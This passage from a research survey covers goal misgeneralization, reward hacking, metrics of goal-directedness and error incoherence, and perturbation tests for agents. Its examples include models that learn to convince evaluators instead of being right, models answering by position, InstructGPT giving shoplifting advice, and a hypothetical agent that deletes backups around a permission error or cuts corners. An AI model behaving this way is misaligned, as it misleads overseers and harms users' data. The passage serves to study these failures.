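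This meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Gopher could do the sum, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. But "ask a question, then answer" is also a simple reaction, like the thermostat's, that Gopher could have copied from the ten samples. The error was competent and repeatable, but it gives almost no reason to think that Gopher was pursuing questions as an outcome. The definition deliberately leaves open whether it was, so an evaluator needs further evidence to predict that the model will overcome obstacles to ask its question.

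The agent itself can also cause the change in situation. In Tree Gridworld, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down nearly all the trees, then spent a long period with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues count the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. One could equally say that the agent had not yet learned to chop sustainably, and for a system that is still learning, the choice between these descriptions may depend on whether it can recover. The agent could not recover in versions where felled forests never grew back.

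### Wrong reward or wrong lesson

A system can also competently pursue an unintended target because its reward was wrong from the start, a problem known as reward misspecification. One example is the camera system described in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which earned reward for detecting people and so locked on to them. When a system exploits such a flaw, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

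Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how the bad behaviour scores on the reward, which an evaluator can check. It scores highly if the reward was misspecified and poorly if the goal misgeneralized. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned nothing, so its reward was sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a misspecified reward, in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Those answers scored well on that feedback.

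Shah and colleagues make the same point with three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they build into the training, and the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the first and second is misspecification, and a gap between the second and third is goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals, as Alice's bookings were.

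The check requires a record of the reward, which an outside evaluator seldom has. Shah and colleagues faced this problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have been trained mostly on innocent questions, where being informative never conflicted with being harmless, in which case the advice would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy. Shah and colleagues did not decide whether the advice was goal misgeneralization.

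Neither verdict would make the behaviour incoherent, but the fix depends on which one is right. A wrong reward needs correcting, while a correct reward that is consistent with several goals needs training situations in which those goals lead to different behaviour.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision among n options, the score is

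MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(choice)] − ln(1/n)

Here E is the average over the system's actual choices, and P_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). β represents competence. When β is zero the choices are random, and as it increases the system picks the best option more reliably. MEG is short for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because for each level of success the method assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

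MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which reproduces the 80 percent. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always avoids it, since that is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

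In a small gridworld with a cliff, the score for the intended goal fell when the researchers mixed in more random moves, as it should. It also fell for perfect policies when they enlarged the goal area. An outcome is weak evidence of a goal if many kinds of behaviour would bring it about. This also applies to unwanted outcomes that an AI agent could easily have stumbled into.

This measure is difficult to apply to language models. Any system that always responds in the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own output, so scoring a model on the text it writes is uninformative. The evaluator has to choose outcomes in the world instead, and may choose the wrong ones. The score also holds only for the range of situations the evaluator tested. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would both have seemed to explain the agent's behaviour very well.

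Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula compares three average scores on a task:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

A goal-directedness of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means that it did no better than random choices. For example, if random choices score 10, full use of the model's abilities scores 18, and the model scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

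The score a model would get if it fully used its ability is hard to determine. The researchers estimated it by testing each subtask alone. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each height measurement was noisy, but repeating it improved the estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

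The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all long since superseded. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

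This measure separates inability from a failure to use an ability, which counting errors cannot do, but it covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from a lack of effort or from competent pursuit of brevity, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The measure also relies on the model doing its best on the subtasks.

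### Looking inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigated text versions of grid mazes to reach a goal square. In one variant, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Another variant had the key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went towards the key.

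This resembles the Keys and Chests result, but the effect was much weaker. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of those runs, so calling the key its target would be an exaggeration. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association.

The researchers also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map was correct for about 70 percent of cells and put the model and the goal roughly where they were. When the model made a move that was wrong in the real maze, the move was right on this map 57.9 percent of the time on average. Many of the errors may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong idea of the maze, though an evaluator who saw only the behaviour might have attributed them to a lack of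 goal-directedness.

The share ranged from 88.4 percent in fairly open mazes to 37.4 percent in the most complex ones. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they intervened in every layer at once, so they regard the causal link as unproven.

*Agents and Devices* treated its probability as subjective, dependent on the observer's background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. The path between the two balloons showed that the judgement does depend on the observer. But two observers who write down their candidate goals and devices can see where they disagree, and then look for a situation in which their candidates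 predict different behaviour. The permeable wall settled such a disagreement without any agreement on what a goal is.

### Later studies of goal misgeneralization

In the 2022 experiments, researchers mostly chose one proxy and showed that an agent followed it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether agents behave coherently when training leaves their preferences open. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects, many unlike anything in its training, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

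To test for coherence, they gave every object a score for each agent, such that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73 percent of cases. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even when that stage did not reward them.

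These agents generalised by shape more than by colour, while the agent that chose the yellow gem did the opposite. Both results come from networks trained on images of mazes, so an evaluator should be wary of assuming which proxy a new system has learned. The study suggests that behaviour in unfamiliar situations can be orderly even when nobody trained it to be, so strange behaviour alone is weak evidence of incoherence.

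Researchers have also looked for ways to prevent the failure without knowing the proxy beforehand. Placing coins at random worked because somebody had already noticed that the coin never moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports progress with a method that favours training levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. Regret tends to be high in levels where the proxy leads away from the real goal. Favouring the levels with the lowest scores is less reliable, because in some levels no agent can score well.

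For language models, the closest counterpart to CoinRun is *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). The paper describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position instead of content, and they did the same on kinds of question that were not in training. Despite "reward hacking" in its title, the paper classifies this as goal misgeneralization because A was the correct answer to every training question.

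It is less clear whether the models were pursuing anything. "Choose A" is about as short as a rule can be, and a model following it takes no steps towards an outcome between reading the question and answering. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) offers a formal definition that would help with part of the problem. The definition requires an agent to be robustly capable in the new situation, so that its failure to pursue the correct goal "is not just a capability failure". A model that can still work out the right answer and picks A regardless would meet that requirement, but this wouldn't show that the model would do anything more elaborate to bring about an A.

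## Splitting errors into bias and variance

Testing a system for goal-directedness requires a list of goals it might have, but the method in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) requires only a right answer. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and measured how much of its error stayed the same from run to run. They treat the constant part, the bias, as the sign of misalignment and the varying part, the variance, as the sign of incoherence. This split describes a model's errors well but is unreliable for diagnosing their cause, because a model can have a large bias simply because it does not know the answer, and a large variance even though it follows a fixed rule.

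### How the split works

Statisticians normally use bias and variance to judge a training method. They train a model many times on slightly different data, then compare the average prediction with the truth (bias) and the individual predictions with their average (variance). Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only the conditions of each run. They sampled tokens afresh in every run, and for the multiple-choice benchmarks they also changed the example questions placed before the real one, using ten different sets with three runs each.

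They write an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the list for the correct answer, f the list for the model's answer on one run, and f̄ the average of f over all runs. With squared error, the split is

E[‖y − f‖²] = ‖y − f̄‖² + E[‖f − f̄‖²]

error = bias² + variance

Here E is an average over runs, and ‖ ‖² means squaring each difference and adding up the results. For a whole set of questions,

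error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Error incoherence is 0 when a model makes exactly the same error on every run, and it approaches 1 as variation between runs accounts for nearly all of the error. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. A model that fails once in a thousand runs can have a higher error incoherence than one that fails on half of them.

To find how many runs are needed, the researchers gave o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question 100 times. About 30 runs were enough for a stable average across the benchmark, but not for individual questions, where further runs kept producing rare answers. An evaluator testing one worrying prompt may therefore need many more than 30 runs.

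### A question with four options

Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. A wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because the model assigns 0 to A when it should assign 1, and 1 to another option when it should assign 0. The table compares three models.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
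| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A or B at even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the average answer is 1/2 for A and 1/6 for each of the others, so the squared bias is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)², or 1/3. The last two models are wrong equally often, but the one whose wrong answers are all B has the lower error incoherence.

The model that always answers B scores 0, as would a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal. But the first model may only have a misconception. A student who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will also give the same wrong answer every time.

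The model that alternates between A and B may be following a strict rule. Suppose half of the runs include a remark that the user favours B, and the model answers B exactly when the remark is there. Its error incoherence over all runs is still 0.5. If the evaluator separates the runs, those with the remark have an error incoherence of 0, and those without it contain no errors. Pooling the runs therefore hides the rule. Something similar could have happened in the multiple-choice experiments, since the sample questions differed between runs and anything in them might have acted as a cue.

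So bias can be plain ignorance, and variance can hide a target that the model pursues only under certain conditions.

### Logarithms, unit tests and open answers

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues measured error with logarithms instead of squares. The error on one run is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the split becomes

E[−ln f(correct)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

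D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average f̄ is now a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Some models gave a probability for each option. Others chose a single letter, which amounts to giving every other option a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the researchers replaced each zero with about one in a trillion. They report that squares and logarithms led to similar trends.

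For programming tasks, the list of numbers comes from unit tests, short programs that each check one function. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs a real software project, and unit tests show whether the repair works. The researchers ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded 1 for each test passed and 0 for each test failed. If a test passes in a fraction p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error incoherence, the variance divided by the error, therefore equals the pass rate p. For example, a test that passes in 21 of 30 runs has an error of 0.3, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.7.

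Error incoherence can also be high when an agent has a stable target. For example, an agent might reliably cut corners to finish early but skip a different part of the job each time. It would fail different tests on different runs and so score high, even though it pursues the same unintended target in every run.

The researchers also used questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In the multiple-choice version, each question has a desired answer, so errors can be split into bias and variance as usual. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, switched between two answers on almost every run of one question about disconnection, which the researchers chose as one of the most variable in the set. For the open-ended version, they used a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and measured how widely the lists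 scattered. They could not calculate bias or error incoherence because there was no right answer to compare against. Some of the scatter presumably comes from harmless differences in wording.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Hägele and colleagues describe them all as frontier models when they did the research in summer 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

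The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. Error incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, both for graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and for the multiple-choice safety questions. On SWE-bench, it was higher for tasks in which agents took more actions. The rate of increase differed between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

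Models may reason longer about harder questions, so length may only be a proxy for difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. The method also assumes that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that always gives the correct answer counts as biased. On easy questions, where few real errors remain, a few mistakes in the key could account for much of the total error and lower error incoherence.

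The researchers' reply to the first worry also addresses the second. They split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence than the shorter ones, although accuracy was similar in both halves. Both halves contain the same questions with the same answer keys, so neither difficulty nor faulty keys can easily explain the gap.

That comparison leaves other explanations open. On many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be built for any of them. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Or an unusual first step may lead both to a long run and to an unusual answer. The experiment does not separate these possibilities from an effect of length itself. The cause may not matter much for forecasting, since if long runs end in scattered errors, a developer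 should expect them whatever the reason, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to make a model more consistent by having it think less.

A reasoning budget is a setting that lets a model think for longer on every question. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with larger budgets backtrack and correct themselves more, but the companies do not publish how the settings work. The researchers counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction, and found no clear pattern.

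### Larger models and the trouble with the ratio

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were also less incoherent on the easy questions, but on the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest questions. As size increased, bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

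Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined the same data and found a problem with the logarithmic measure. When models answer with a single letter, the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes, so the method counts the whole error as variance, however rare the error is. Using the original researchers' code, they scored a made-up model that is right 8 times out of 9 and got an error incoherence of 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 got 0.125.

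The four-option example changes in the same way. With logarithms, the model that answers A half the time scores 1.00 instead of 0.67, and the one that alternates between A and B scores 0.95 instead of 0.5. Squared error reduces the problem but does not remove it. If all of a model's errors on a question fall on one option, its error incoherence with squared error equals its accuracy on that question.

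Graham and colleagues show that, over many questions, the logarithmic ratio is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer on each of 30 questions, and is wrong one time in five on another 20. On an average pass through the test it makes 34 errors, of which 4 are departures from its usual answer, so its error incoherence is about 0.12. A larger model is always wrong on only 5 questions, and wrong one time in ten on the same 20. It makes 7 errors, of which 2 are departures, so its error incoherence is about 0.29. The larger model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its error incoherence is more than twice as high because its total errors fell by a larger proportion.

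Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and the same happened on GPQA. This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who set out to measure the make-up of the errors. In the example above, lapses do make up a larger share of the bigger model's remaining errors. But given Graham and colleagues' results, the trend is not evidence that larger models behave less consistently.

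This criticism does less to weaken the finding about reasoning length. The flaw makes error incoherence rise with accuracy, but accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning. The flaw alone would therefore have made incoherence fall as reasoning got longer, which is the opposite of the observed trend.

### Averaging and voting

If errors vary between runs, combining several runs should cancel some of them out. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging the probabilities within groups of E answers, an arrangement known as an ensemble. With groups of up to 32, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change, as theory predicts:

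error = bias² + variance / E

For the model that alternates between A and B, averaging eight runs cuts the variance from 0.5 to about 0.06. The total error drops from 1 to 0.56, and further averaging cannot bring it below the bias of 0.5. Error incoherence falls to 0.11 because most of the remaining error is bias.

Developers more often take a vote and keep the most common answer. This works when a model gives the correct answer, A, half the time and spreads the rest across many other answers, because A will nearly always win. If the model gives A and a wrong answer, B, equally often, either is equally likely to win. If it answers B in 60 percent of runs, voting makes it answer B almost every time.

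Whether voting helps therefore depends on how often the wrong answers agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The measure is the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If three of four wrong answers agree, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer problems on which a vote could pick a wrong answer, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

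This result and the finding that longer reasoning goes with more variance can both be true, although they look like opposites. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short. Althoubi also looked only at whether wrong answers agree, while variance includes switching between right and wrong answers.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging and voting are of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo its actions and try again. Voting among copies of one model also doesn't correct the faults they all share.

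### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Benchmarks are of little use for testing whether a model learns what to aim for before it learns how to get there, so Hägele and colleagues ran a small experiment. They wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was bowl-shaped, with four dimensions, and far steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the optimiser's paths as strings of digits and trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each next step.

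They then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points. Bias reflects how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the bowl, and variance reflects how widely the end points scatter. Both shrank as the networks grew, but bias shrank much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

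*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted in February 2026, argues that bias caused by inability differs from bias caused by an inclination. The small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they could not follow the path, so calling them misaligned would be hard to justify on this view. The critique concludes that the experiment offers almost no evidence about highly capable systems with wrong goals. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that inability can itself produce a steady tendency, and that measured trends in small systems have often predicted the behaviour of large ones better than thought experiments have.

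The objection seems right about this experiment. All the training paths led to the bottom of the same bowl, so the networks, unlike the CoinRun agent, had no second goal to pursue instead. Falling bias shows that the networks became better at a task with only one possible target. The variance is also unusual. The networks always chose their most probable token, so the variance came from the different starting points, and repeated runs from the same point would have shown none.

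### Where bias comes from

Hägele and colleagues accept that bias has more than one source, and they propose a further split:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term, bias_mesa, is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the objective it was trained on. (The name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that is itself an optimiser.) The second is the gap between that training objective and what the developers intended. The researchers believe this second gap was not serious in their benchmarks, because the score rewarded what they wanted. They expect better training to shrink both variance and bias_mesa, which would leave a badly chosen objective as the main source of error, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

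This split resembles the three objectives that Shah and colleagues distinguish. A misspecified reward belongs in bias_spec, and goal misgeneralization in bias_mesa. But bias_mesa also includes errors from ordinary ignorance. The agent that runs past the coin and the student who names Sydney both depart, on average, from a correct objective. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator still has to determine whether the model could have done what was wanted, which the split does not show. Hägele and colleagues also did not estimate the two terms in their experiments.

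### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The original paper called its ratio "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this name encourages readers to take a narrow statistical result as a claim about incoherence in the everyday sense. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken program that prints the same output for every question would count as perfectly coherent.

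One of the researchers replied that the first of these models would be safer, because its errors would not add up to the same outcome across runs. That is true of the tasks on which it was measured, but it is less reassuring about new situations. In the CoinRun training levels, an evaluator could easily have found that the agent's few failures were scattered accidents, because its consistent error appeared only when the coin was moved.

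The paper's name and hypothesis come from a 2023 survey that used "coherence" in yet another sense. Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions, by intelligence. Six others ranked the same entities by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals explains what the entity does. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded opinions about coherence in this sense, and it gives little support to a claim about the variance of errors, because an entity such as a large company may pursue many goals at once yet behave quite predictably.

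In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to separate it from how often a model errs. They had described the results as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and changed this to "a piece of evidence". They also changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and they describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

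Hägele and colleagues kept their main argument. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2026, they still predict that future AIs will be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". They also kept a theoretical argument for expecting variance. A language model moves from state to state as it produces text, and of all possible systems that do this, only a vanishingly small fraction optimise a fixed goal. So nobody should expect a model to be a coherent optimiser unless developers work hard to make it one.

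According to the critique, systems that can write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training produces them anyway, and AI companies are working hard to build models that solve difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers agreed that every useful property takes effort to train, but thought that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, regardless of how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, because if coherent pursuit of a goal and pursuit of the right goal are both rare and both have to be trained, their rarity is no reason to expect one before the other.

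### Studies of newer models

Researchers working with newer models have mostly measured other kinds of consistency. Graham and colleagues observed that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers offered a neutral option in a similar comparison, GPT-4o took it every time.

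They therefore wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. This is good evidence that the models rarely contradict themselves on simple matters, but it does not show how their errors divide between bias and variance on long, difficult tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variance.

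Models trained to misbehave did much worse. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which earlier work had found to give misaligned answers on many other subjects. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. Another had learned from biographical details to identify itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Researchers usually assess such models by counting their misaligned answers. A high count does not show whether a model has a stable unintended target or jumps between several personalities. The insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of its inconsistency may come from damaged abilities, although most of the other retrained models had no such loss.

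Graham and colleagues also turned the idea of splitting runs by cue into a formula. They asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as a tip or a threat, and divided the total spread of answers into two parts:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

H(G) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of spread that is zero when they all agree. H(G | V) is the average spread among answers to the same version of the question, and I(G; V) is the extra spread that comes from differences between versions. The model that answers B exactly when the user favours B has a total spread of ln 2, or 0.69, all of which belongs to I(G; V). If the same model tossed a coin instead, all of the spread would belong to H(G | V). In the retrained models whose answers varied appreciably, the spread within a single version was several times larger than the spread due to the cue, so most of their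 inconsistency was not a response to these particular additions. An untested cue could still have mattered.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) separated passing noise from lasting inconsistency in seven models from late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Potash asked each model for several probabilities that should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model thinks a news source has a 60 percent chance of being careful, and that its report has a 90 percent chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50 percent chance if not. The model should then give the report a 74 percent chance of being true, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it says 80 percent when asked directly, it contradicts itself. Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings to see which contradictions remained.

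Two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, contradicted themselves by the same amount on average. Averaging over different wordings would remove much of GLM's contradictions, which mostly changed with the wording, but not Gemini's, which persisted. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini in log-odds, though with only 83 comparisons per model the margins of error overlap. Potash found no sign that a model contradicted itself more when it reasoned for longer about the same question. Self-contradiction is a different property from error incoherence, so this result does not refute the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to extend that finding to every kind of consistency.

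*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested current models on easy tasks, each in four similar versions. For the 12 best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. These models solved all four versions only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Different models tended to fail the same version, though an evaluator looking at one model at a time might attribute its failures to chance. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of 18 models failed a particular version. Of the 108 runs on that version, 78 failed, compared with only 11 failed runs across the other three versions combined. Something in that version triggered the error, and an evaluator could find it only by comparing the versions.

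## Perturbation and fault-injection tests

Once a model has failed, an evaluator can change something that should make no difference and run the task again. For example, if an agent deleted the backups when a user asked it to tidy a folder, the evaluator might rerun the task as is, reword the request, rename some files, or move the backups to another drive. None of these changes affects what the agent should do, so a competent agent with the intended objective would leave the backups alone every time.

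If the agent fails differently from run to run, deleting backups in one, misfiling photographs in another and stopping halfway in a third, the failure is probably an incoherent error. If the failure disappears, it depended on some detail of the original setting, such as a misleading file name. The most worrying result is that the agent deletes the backups wherever they are, even when it first has to search for them or get around a permission error.

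A failure that persists after a perturbation is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing an objective, since a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom every time. The evidence is stronger if the agent changes its actions when it must to reach the same result, so the most informative perturbations block its usual route. If the evaluator moves the backups and the agent deletes whatever is now in the old location, it was probably following a fixed routine.

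A failure that disappears can mislead too. Perhaps the agent deletes backups only when the disk is nearly full, and the evaluator happened to move them to an emptier one. The agent may then have a stable target that it pursues only under certain conditions. (Changes that alter what the model stands to gain are a separate kind of test, because a goal-directed model ought to respond to them.)

### Where to make the change

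Sampling is the easiest thing to vary. Running the same prompt again with fresh random draws shows whether the failure was due to chance, provided there are enough runs. A failure that occurs in 2 percent of runs has a 67 percent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns, and the evaluator needs about 150 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The same arithmetic applies to every other perturbation. If a rare failure is absent from 20 runs after the evaluator rewords the request, the new wording may not be the reason.

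Rewording helps identify misreadings, since an agent that misunderstood one phrase may understand another. Changes to the tools and surroundings show whether the agent relied on incidental details, such as the order of the fields in a database. The evaluator can also use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a tool timeout or error, to see how the system responds. A tool error differs slightly from a perturbation because it changes the right next step, which is now to retry or find another way. But the right outcome is the same, and the evaluator can see which outcome the agent tries to restore.

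Changing the weights is the most drastic perturbation because, unlike rewording a request, it produces a slightly different model, which may have lost some of its abilities. The evaluator therefore has to measure those abilities again before drawing conclusions about goals.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned several of these tests into standard scores in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service assistant. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

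They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow users to set it. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. With five runs, a single task can have these scores:

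| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails therefore scores as highly as one that always succeeds. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. Five runs give only a rough estimate, though. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some sets of five look consistent by chance.

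Trajectory consistency measures whether the agent takes the same actions on the way. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order:

C_traj(types) = 1 − average of JSD(p_i, p_j)

C_traj(order) = 1 − average of [edits(a_i, a_j) / length of the longer sequence]

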